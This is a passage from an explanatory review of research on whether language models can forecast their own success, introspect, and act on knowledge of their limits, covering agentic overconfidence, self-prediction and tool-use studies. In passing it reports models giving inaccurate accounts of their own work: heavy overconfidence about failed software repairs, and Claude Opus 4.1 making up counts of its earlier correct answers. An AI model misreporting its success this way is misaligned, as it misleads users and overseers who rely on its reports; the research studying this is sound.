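More information can make a forecast worse, as it did for the Sonnet models. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which helped distinguish the two. But it kept rising on the failures until the gap had shrunk. The models may have taken each edit or completed step as progress, whether or not it brought them closer to a working solution. Several of them regained some of their ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

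Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their results on the long tasks, and were sometimes worse. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on LifeEval, where everything the model needed was in the question or in widely published tables. A forecast about a software repair depends on whether the model will notice its own mistakes, which is harder to work out by reasoning in advance.

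### Asking a model to look for bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on harder repairs. They extended P(IK) to the "probability that I succeed" and measured it on 100 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. One copy of a model did the repair and another copy forecast whether the repair would succeed. The forecaster could read the project's files but couldn't run any code. It made its forecast before the repair, partway through, or after seeing the finished changes.

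| Model | Actual success | Forecast after repair | AUROC before repair | AUROC after repair | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. After a repair, it predicted a 77% success rate, but the real rate was 22%. Before the repair, it predicted 99% on average, so its forecasts hardly differed between easy and hard tasks. Across all three models and all methods, 62% of forecasts for failed repairs were 70% or higher, and only 11% of forecasts for successful repairs were below 30%.

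All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the repair than after it, even though they had less information then. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be chance. GPT-5.2 Codex's AUROC before the repair was 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.50 to 0.75. One case suggests how predictions might get worse after the repair. The task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the repair, the forecast was a 45% chance of success, with a note that the setting's exact name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After the forecaster read a neat-looking solution, the forecast rose to 82%, but the solution failed.

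In Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts of success made partway through a repair fell as the work went on, whereas those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate. The later forecasts were no more informative than the earlier ones, because they fell about as much for repairs that worked as for those that didn't. It isn't clear why confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies, because they used different tasks and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read the record of the work.

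Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for the final review. They told the model to look for edge cases and ways the repair could fail before giving a probability, instead of just asking whether the repair was correct. This cut overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one task, a repair that turned out to fail added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. In an ordinary review, the model noted that the change matched the surrounding code and put the probability that it was correct at 85%. When told to look for bugs, the model followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the new field out, and gave 25%.

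Lower forecasts look better calibrated whenever most repairs fail, so the researchers checked whether the new instructions lowered forecasts more for repairs that failed than for those that worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount for both, 11 points for working repairs and 12 for failed ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. A simple statistical correction to its ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration than the search for bugs did. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for working repairs and 18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These two models seem to have found real faults, though the differences weren't statistically significant. This kind of review also cost about twice as much.

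When Kaddour and colleagues had the models judge one another's repairs, the forecasts were too high in every combination, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points above its own.

### Do newer and larger models do better?

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models that differed mainly in size. The larger models were better at judging their own answers, and their P(IK) predictions generalised better from trivia to other tasks. Comparisons between commercial models are less clear because developers change many things at once. Barkan and colleagues found steady improvement only among Claude models.

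*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared one large model with two small ones on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal, such as configuring servers and processing data. The large model, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest that anyone can download. The small ones are Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B, a version of the same model with extra training on terminal tasks. Each model read a task's description and forecast its own chance of success before starting.

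The table gives percentages for two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each forecast is the success rate plus the gap the researchers reported.

| Model | TBLite, success | TBLite, forecast | TBLite, gap | Terminal-Bench, success | Terminal-Bench, forecast | Terminal-Bench, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 86 | 13 | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55 | 77 | 22 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
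| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 80 | 38 | 22 | 63 | 41 |

The large model gave the highest forecasts on both benchmarks, but it was the least overconfident because it also solved the most tasks. On TBLite, the gap between Tmax-9B's forecast and its actual success rate was 16 points smaller than that of the model it came from, and 13 of those points came from solving more tasks. All three models gave lower forecasts on the harder benchmark, but their forecasts fell slightly less than their success rates, which is another example of the hard-easy effect.

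On a task involving a login system, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its forecast, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was more accurate on another task, where it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

GLM-5.2, the large model, had the best Brier score of the three on TBLite, at 0.21. Predicting its overall success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better. Overconfidence hurt its score more than any knowledge of which tasks were harder helped. The same is true of the small models, which scored 0.30 and 0.40.

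Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise success afterwards. They took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had every model pick the one most likely to have worked. A random choice would find a successful attempt on 42% of the tasks, and a perfect judge would find one on 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when judging its own attempts, while the larger GLM-5.2 reached 65%. GLM-5.2's own success rate on the tasks can't explain the difference, because both models judged the same attempts.

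No one seems to have published comparable forecasts from the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On the same tests, they would probably be less overconfident simply because they fail less often. The best system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 completes 87% of the tasks, so even if it predicted certain success every time, it would be overconfident by only 13 points, less than GLM-5.2. AUROC would be more informative because it measures whether a model gives lower forecasts to the tasks it fails.

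## Does a model know itself better than an outside observer could?

Suppose a model gives itself a 10% chance of knowing where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, and then names the wrong town. Its forecast was good, but that has three possible explanations.

The model may have relied on cues in the question, such as its obscurity. A reader who knew nothing about this model could have made the same forecast from those cues. Or the model may have relied on how settled its own answer was. If five towns seemed about equally likely, it was probably guessing. Output consistency measures how settled an answer is, and the confidence that models learn in training seems to follow it closely. Or the model may have had some other access to its state, such as an internal signal that distinguishes a remembered fact from an invented one.

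Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mind that other people can't get in the same way. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your behaviour. To test for something similar in a model, researchers compare what it says about itself with what an outside observer, usually another model, says about it when given the same information. If the observer is just as accurate, there's no reason to assume the model has privileged access.

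*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example from Comsa and Shanahan. After writing a sentence, a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could identify the temperature just as accurately, so the first model's answer may not have come from self-knowledge.

### Cues that anyone could read

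In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The models could reply only "yes" or "no". For each benchmark, the researchers also picked one or two typical models, asked them about every question 20 times, and took the share of "yes" replies as the model's own confidence. They compared this with a consensus, the share of all the models that had said "yes". The table shows how well each measure predicted the typical model's success, measured by AUROC.

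| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Consensus of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Maths | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

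The consensus did at least as well in every row, but it had the advantage that averaging many judgements removes some of the noise in each. Moran and Whiting therefore also compared models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better, provided that their self-assessments reflect their own strengths. They measured this with a correlation that is 0 when relative confidence is unrelated to relative success. The average was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for maths.

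Even these small correlations disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy, except in maths, where the effect came from pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models had often solved it in their written reasoning, so their confidence reflected that attempt. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's confidence is about as good a guide to another model's performance as to its own.

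A yes-or-no reply could hide small differences in how sure the models were. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes any private knowledge a model has about itself hard to detect. To address this second problem, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal values or those of a different model reading the same question. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

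Across all questions, the other model's values were generally about as useful as the model's own. But on about 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own values did about 5% better on factual questions but had no consistent advantage on maths problems.

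So these models seem to hold some private information about which facts they know, though the probes don't show that the models use it. The advantage may be inflated, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed supports the wrong prediction.

Cues can also explain results that seem to require access to internal values. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B example sentences with labels calculated from its own internal values, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that simple classifiers did as well as the model or better when given only the token embeddings, the values that represent the input before the model processes it, so the model could have succeeded by relying on what the sentences were about.

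### Predicting one's own behaviour

In the best-known experiment on privileged access, the outside observer can study thousands of examples of the model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to say what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete a given sentence. The correct answer was the second character of what the model wrote when it actually received the sentence. Models also had to predict whether their response would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. They had to answer without written reasoning.

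Without training, the models did about as well as if they had always named the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers trained the models on six kinds of task and tested them on six others, but the properties to predict, such as the second character, stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows the results for one pair.

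| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being better at prediction. More training data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage was less than one point for GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

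A model might also have memorised facts about itself in training. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also changed its responses to other prompts, but included no new examples of GPT-4o predicting its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorised facts about the old behaviour, its predictions would have matched that behaviour more often than the new one.

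The models also learned something about how much their answers varied. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. Llama's predictions came to reflect such probabilities, even though the training examples contained only the most likely response. Training on its own behaviour reduced the average error of its predictions from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

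### Is it only computing the answer?

One objection is that a model may just work out its answer and then report a property of it. Asked for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally produce "Fuji" and then report "u". On this view, the model is doing the original task with one more step, rather than examining itself.

Binder and colleagues accept that this may well be how their models do it, and call it self-simulation. They had foreseen a simpler version of the objection, that a model asked for its whole response could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just complete the sentence. So they asked for a property of the response, which the model would have to work out from its answer without writing the answer down first. Their definition of introspection also requires only that a model can report facts about itself that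 an outsider with the same training data can't, however the model gets them.

Singh and colleagues agree that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but they argue that introspection also requires the report to come from a representation about the model's own state, as the thought "I was guessing" is about an earlier thought. All of a model's computations use its internal values, including those that judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold, which could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

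Self-simulation can only partly help a model recognise its limits, because it shows what the model would answer but not whether that answer is true. A model that simulated its immediate reply to "how many w's are in waspbewwy?" would get the same wrong number it would have given anyway. At best, it could notice that several numbers were almost equally likely. Self-simulation could therefore help a model forecast its accuracy from how settled its answer is, but the forecast would miss confident mistakes.

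The failures in Binder and colleagues' experiments fit this account, because a model can't work through a long text internally before producing a token. The models couldn't beat the simple baseline when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. Training also didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

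In one of the failures, Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a question that sometimes makes models drop a correct answer. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%, so Llama showed no special insight into its own behaviour.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) questions the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. These models differ in training data and design, so neither is a good substitute for the other. A model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. If so, a near-identical model should predict it almost as well, even without access to its internals.

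They tested this with grammar, where a researcher can measure a model's knowledge without asking it anything. Take "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the difference

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

shows which one it favours and how strongly. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one reply over the other. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of another model.

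Song and colleagues ran this test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs were nearly identical, including OLMo models that differed only in their random starting values. The models were good at grammar by both measures, so they understood the questions. But the correlation between a model's replies and its own sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its replies matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well. After accounting for how similar the models were, the researchers found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than another model's.

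The same was true in a second experiment, where the models chose which of two words should come next. It included nonsensical sentences and random strings of words, which had no correct answer that could have made all the models agree.

These findings conflict with Binder and colleagues' less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues tested models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before that training. Song and colleagues also note that a null result can't rule out introspection in larger or commercial models. The missing experiment would combine the two designs by training a near-twin to predict a model's behaviour. If the twin predicted the model as well as the model predicts itself, successful self-prediction would depend on running a similar computation, not on access that only the model has. The October 2026 survey *Agentic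 Large Language Models* contrasts the two studies and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Answering or delegating

Most of these experiments rely on what a model reports about itself. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about self-reflection, so they can produce convincing reports without any self-knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a difficult trial. Ackerman used two games to test 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

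In the Delegate Game, a model first sees a record of 50 questions with its own answers and a teammate's. The record shows which of the teammate's answers were right, but not which of the model's were. The model then answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should delegate those.

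The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model had already answered all of them in a separate test, so Ackerman could check whether it delegated the questions it had got wrong. Because some questions look hard to everyone, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are related after removing what other factors can explain. These factors were the question's topic, length and share of non-letter characters and, depending on the question set, the type of answer or how difficult people had rated the question. When a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also removed the effect of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

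Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong. The effect was weak. The highest partial correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3, which accounts for 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Ackerman also compared the decisions with how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the options A to D in the earlier test. The partial correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5. This is the study's clearest evidence that models act on something besides cues in the question, namely how settled their answer is. The result gives no reason to assume that they have any further access to their state.

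The models also relied heavily on cues and often misused them. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever achieved a higher team score than the better player would have achieved alone, and the gain was just 5 to 9 percentage points. OpenAI's models were usually too reluctant to delegate, sometimes even to a teammate with a perfect record.

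Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without being asked, and its explanations support Ackerman's distrust of self-reports. In one, it wrote that it had got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right, and in another, 32. It had received no feedback on its own answers, so it had made up both numbers.

The successes could have a more mechanical explanation. The model picks its next token from options that include both the answers and delegating. If no answer is much more likely than the others, the model may delegate without judging its confidence. Ackerman tested this by having selected models first decide only whether to answer, then showing them the question again. The effect weakened but generally remained, so competition between tokens explains at most part of it.

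### Avoiding an answer it can't see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test and told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. It doesn't see that answer, but has to give a different one. To do so reliably, it has to work out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured how often this happens with a neutral prompt, which said that the response had been lost and asked the model to choose again. The score is

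(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (100% − change rate with the neutral prompt)

If a model changed 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its score would be 40/80, or 0.5. A perfect score is 1. Many newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also score above zero by guessing, by picking an implausible option, or by answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for each of these strategies in the models that provide token probabilities. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores that none of the three strategies could explain. An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer on factual questions, it moved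 to its original second choice 73% of the time. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%.

The models changed their uncertain answers most often, which fits poorly with the idea that they work out their earlier answer. If they did, they should find it easiest to avoid an answer they were sure of, because they could easily tell what they would have said. The words "your answer was incorrect" may simply make a model less likely to choose its top option, which changes its answer only when another option is almost as likely.

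The game also has no outside observer. Different models often favour the same answer, so another model might have guessed the first answer just as well. To find out, researchers could have GPT-4o try to avoid Claude's earlier answers and compare the scores.

### Asking models directly

Models do poorly when researchers simply ask them what they would do, as *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found with 15 models. In one test, each model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which of several given words had been on its list. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 63%, while random guessing would score 50%. All the models said too often that a word had been on their list. Most of the given words hadn't been, so a model could have beaten 50% by answering "no" every time.

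The second test used about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Each model predicted whether it would answer a request, responded to it, and later judged whether its response had been an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were right only 32% of the time. Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, which may have lowered its score, but such a low figure suggests a consistent mistake and not just a lack of information. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse and then giving what they themselves judged to be an answer.

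In the third test, the models ranked four questions at a time by how hard they would find them. Ezra and colleagues defined the actual order by whether the model got a question right and then by how many tokens it used. The larger models put about 70% of the pairs of questions in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%. Reasoning models averaged 68.3%, and comparable models without reasoning 68.7%.

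The benchmark is better at revealing failures than at explaining successes, because another model could probably rank the questions about as well from their wording. Ezra and colleagues didn't test this. The poor results don't show that models lack the relevant information, since Binder and colleagues' models also performed at baseline until they were trained to use it.

### More confidence in an answer labelled as its own

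A chatbot's conversation is divided into the user's messages and the model's replies, so a model judging an answer also receives information about who gave it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this information affects the model's confidence. They presented the same answer to a multiple-choice question either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

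The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the model gave its confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

One might have expected the reverse, since models often agree too readily with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to give it.

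But the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's reply, including those it would never have chosen. The extra confidence came from a label in the conversation, which anyone could read. It can't have come from any trace of how the model reached the answer, because the model never reached most of these answers. The wording of the question also differed slightly, asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may have strengthened the effect.

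This bias explains only part of models' overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues' models overrated one another's software repairs as well as their own. In the multiple-choice test, models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198 and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and still between 135 and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

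Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, which improved calibration in most of their tests. Three of every four answers in the main experiment were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The improvement also appeared on maths word problems and other questions without answer options, where confidence was about 8 to 20 points higher on average when answers were presented as the model's own than when they were presented as the user's. The researchers didn't report an AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the change makes it easier to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

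## Does a model act on what it knows about its limits?

Predicting failure helps a model only if it then acts differently, such as by spelling out a word, running code or declining the task. Access to tools makes it more important for a model to judge its own limits. Yona et al. (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model with tools doesn't need to store every fact, but still has to judge when its own knowledge is good enough. If it misjudges, it either wastes time on unnecessary searches or answers from memory when it should have searched.

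### Needing a calculator and calling one

Cheng and colleagues tested whether four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families call tools when they need them. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without one. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, which ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

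The table gives percentages. A mismatch is either an unnecessary tool call or a failure to make a necessary one. The two columns on how often the models called a tool are calculated from the counts Cheng and colleagues report.

| Questions | Model | Tool needed | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 14 | 76 | 45 | 41.7 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 15 | 26.5 |
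| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 26 | 14 | 38.5 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 25 | 31 | 54.0 |
| Factual | Qwen3-8B | 26 | 32 | 18 | 31.1 |
| Factual | Qwen3-4B | 31 | 40 | 34 | 41.8 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 43 | 21 | 30.8 |
| Factual | Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 26 | 17 | 32.8 |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B had the opposite problem, missing a necessary call on 39.0%. It was slightly more likely to use the calculator on problems it could solve without it than on ones it couldn't. The errors also varied by tool, as Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused the search engine.

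A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch rate equal to the share of questions that needed one. In seven of the eight rows, that share is lower than the measured mismatch rate. But the mismatch rate counts needless and missing calls equally. A needless call to a calculator takes a moment and should still give the right answer, while a missing call may leave the user with a wrong sum. The strict definition of need also raises the number of missing calls.

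### What the probes found

To find out where the mismatches came from, Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the models' internal values. The need probe predicted whether a question needed a tool, and the action probe predicted whether the model would call one. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers of most models. On factual questions, it did so in far fewer places. Hard sums usually have bigger numbers or more terms, but the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a particular model learned the answer. The action probe worked well almost everywhere.

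The weights that a probe learns define a direction in the space of internal values. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model called tools because it needed them, the need and action directions should be similar. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, they were somewhat similar on arithmetic. But the similarity fell close to 0 in the late layers at the question's last token, which determine what the model writes next. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions in its final layer.

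Cheng and colleagues think this explains the mismatches, but it may mostly restate them. Need and action seldom coincided in the models' behaviour, so there was little reason to expect probes trained to predict them to learn similar weights. Even two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The loss of alignment in the Qwen models is more informative, because it suggests that something the two signals share in the middle layers doesn't reach the output.

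Cheng and colleagues also compared three things for each question in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B: whether it needed a tool, what the need probe predicted, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe was right about whether a tool was needed, but the model did not act accordingly. They call this the "knowing-doing gap". It often occurred even when the probe's prediction was close to certain.

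Another of their experiments gives a minimum for its size. On new questions, they forced a tool call when the need probe predicted need and blocked one otherwise, so any remaining mismatches were the probe's mistakes. On arithmetic, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the probe was right on at least 77% of Qwen's original mismatches and 61% of Llama's. On factual questions, the minimum is only 35% for Qwen and 45% for Llama.

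Never calling the calculator would have cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches to about 14%, so most of its improvement on arithmetic did not require knowing which problems were hard. The same policy would have left Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches at about 41%, so its improvement did depend on distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

### Asking the model first

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues first asked each model to reply "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool, and then had it answer the question with the tool available. The table shows the results for arithmetic. The column for ordinary calls, made without this prior question, is again calculated from the published counts.

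| Model | MCC, need and ordinary calls | MCC, need and yes/no reply | Actions that contradicted the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 20% |

The models' replies did not reliably match what they needed, but the models usually acted on them. Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" to every factual question and never searched, although it needed to for 28% of them. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which acted against its reply on 36% of the factual questions.

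Asking the models to assess themselves before they answered also changed what they did. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that once a reply is part of the text, the model tends to stay consistent with it. They also warn that people rarely ask a chatbot for such an assessment, so tests that do may not reflect ordinary use.

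### Is the probe reading a belief?

Cheng and colleagues treat the need probe's output as the model's belief about whether it needs help. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling a representation inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to some degree. The representation should be accurate on matters the model could be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change it. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it when producing text.

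High accuracy does not show that a probe detects what it is meant to detect. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A need probe for arithmetic could similarly be detecting long expressions and large numbers rather than need.

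The knowing-doing gap has a more basic problem if a model must use a signal for it to count as knowledge. The more often the model ignores the signal, the weaker the case that it counts. People sometimes fail to act on their beliefs, but those beliefs usually show in other ways, such as in their answers to questions. When Cheng and colleagues asked these models about their need for a tool, the answers also matched the actual need poorly.

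One test would be to push a model's internal values along the need direction and see whether it calls tools more often or expresses more doubt. Cheng and colleagues did this with the action direction and corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions. They argue that the same test would be meaningless for need, because no output faithfully shows what a model believes. Without such a test, their results show only that the internal values contain information that predicts failure.

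### Accepting and declining paid work

Barkan and colleagues found a much closer link between confidence and action when they offered models contracts for short programming tasks, with $1 to gain or lose on each. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see its earlier decisions and the results of the contracts it had accepted. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so that each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. They adjusted the tasks for two models released later. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by choosing perfectly.

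Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, forecasting success on more than half the tasks. Some models became more selective anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and its profits stayed near zero.

Sonnet 3.5 made more money by declining the tasks it was less sure about. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could do. For example, a model that accepts half its contracts and succeeds on 70% of those earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per contract offered, even if its ranking of the tasks is far from perfect.

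Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. For each amount of money a model could have, they found the forecast threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were therefore consistent, but they applied their thresholds to forecasts that were too high.

The thresholds also show how much a model dislikes risk. At the threshold p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value of having w dollars,

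p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no money accepts a contract only when it forecasts a chance of success above 70%. If we set its utilities u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore lowers the model's utility more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains how a small drop in confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts.

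The evidence that the models are rational is that they kept to their thresholds. The researchers also cite the fact that every model's u rises with money, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%.

Even that evidence is limited, because the prompt asked for the forecast and the decision in a single line, with the forecast first, and told the model to decline contracts it wasn't confident about. A model that had just written "40%" would probably write "NO" next, whatever its internal values were. Barkan and colleagues infer that models report their confidence reliably, but testing this would require asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations.

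### Why both findings can hold

The models Barkan and colleagues tested acted on their forecasts, while those Cheng and colleagues tested seemed not to act on what they knew. But the two studies measured different kinds of knowledge. Barkan and colleagues compared the model's decision with a number it had just written. Cheng and colleagues used the output of a probe they had trained on the model's actual successes and failures, and in their main experiment the model wrote no estimate.

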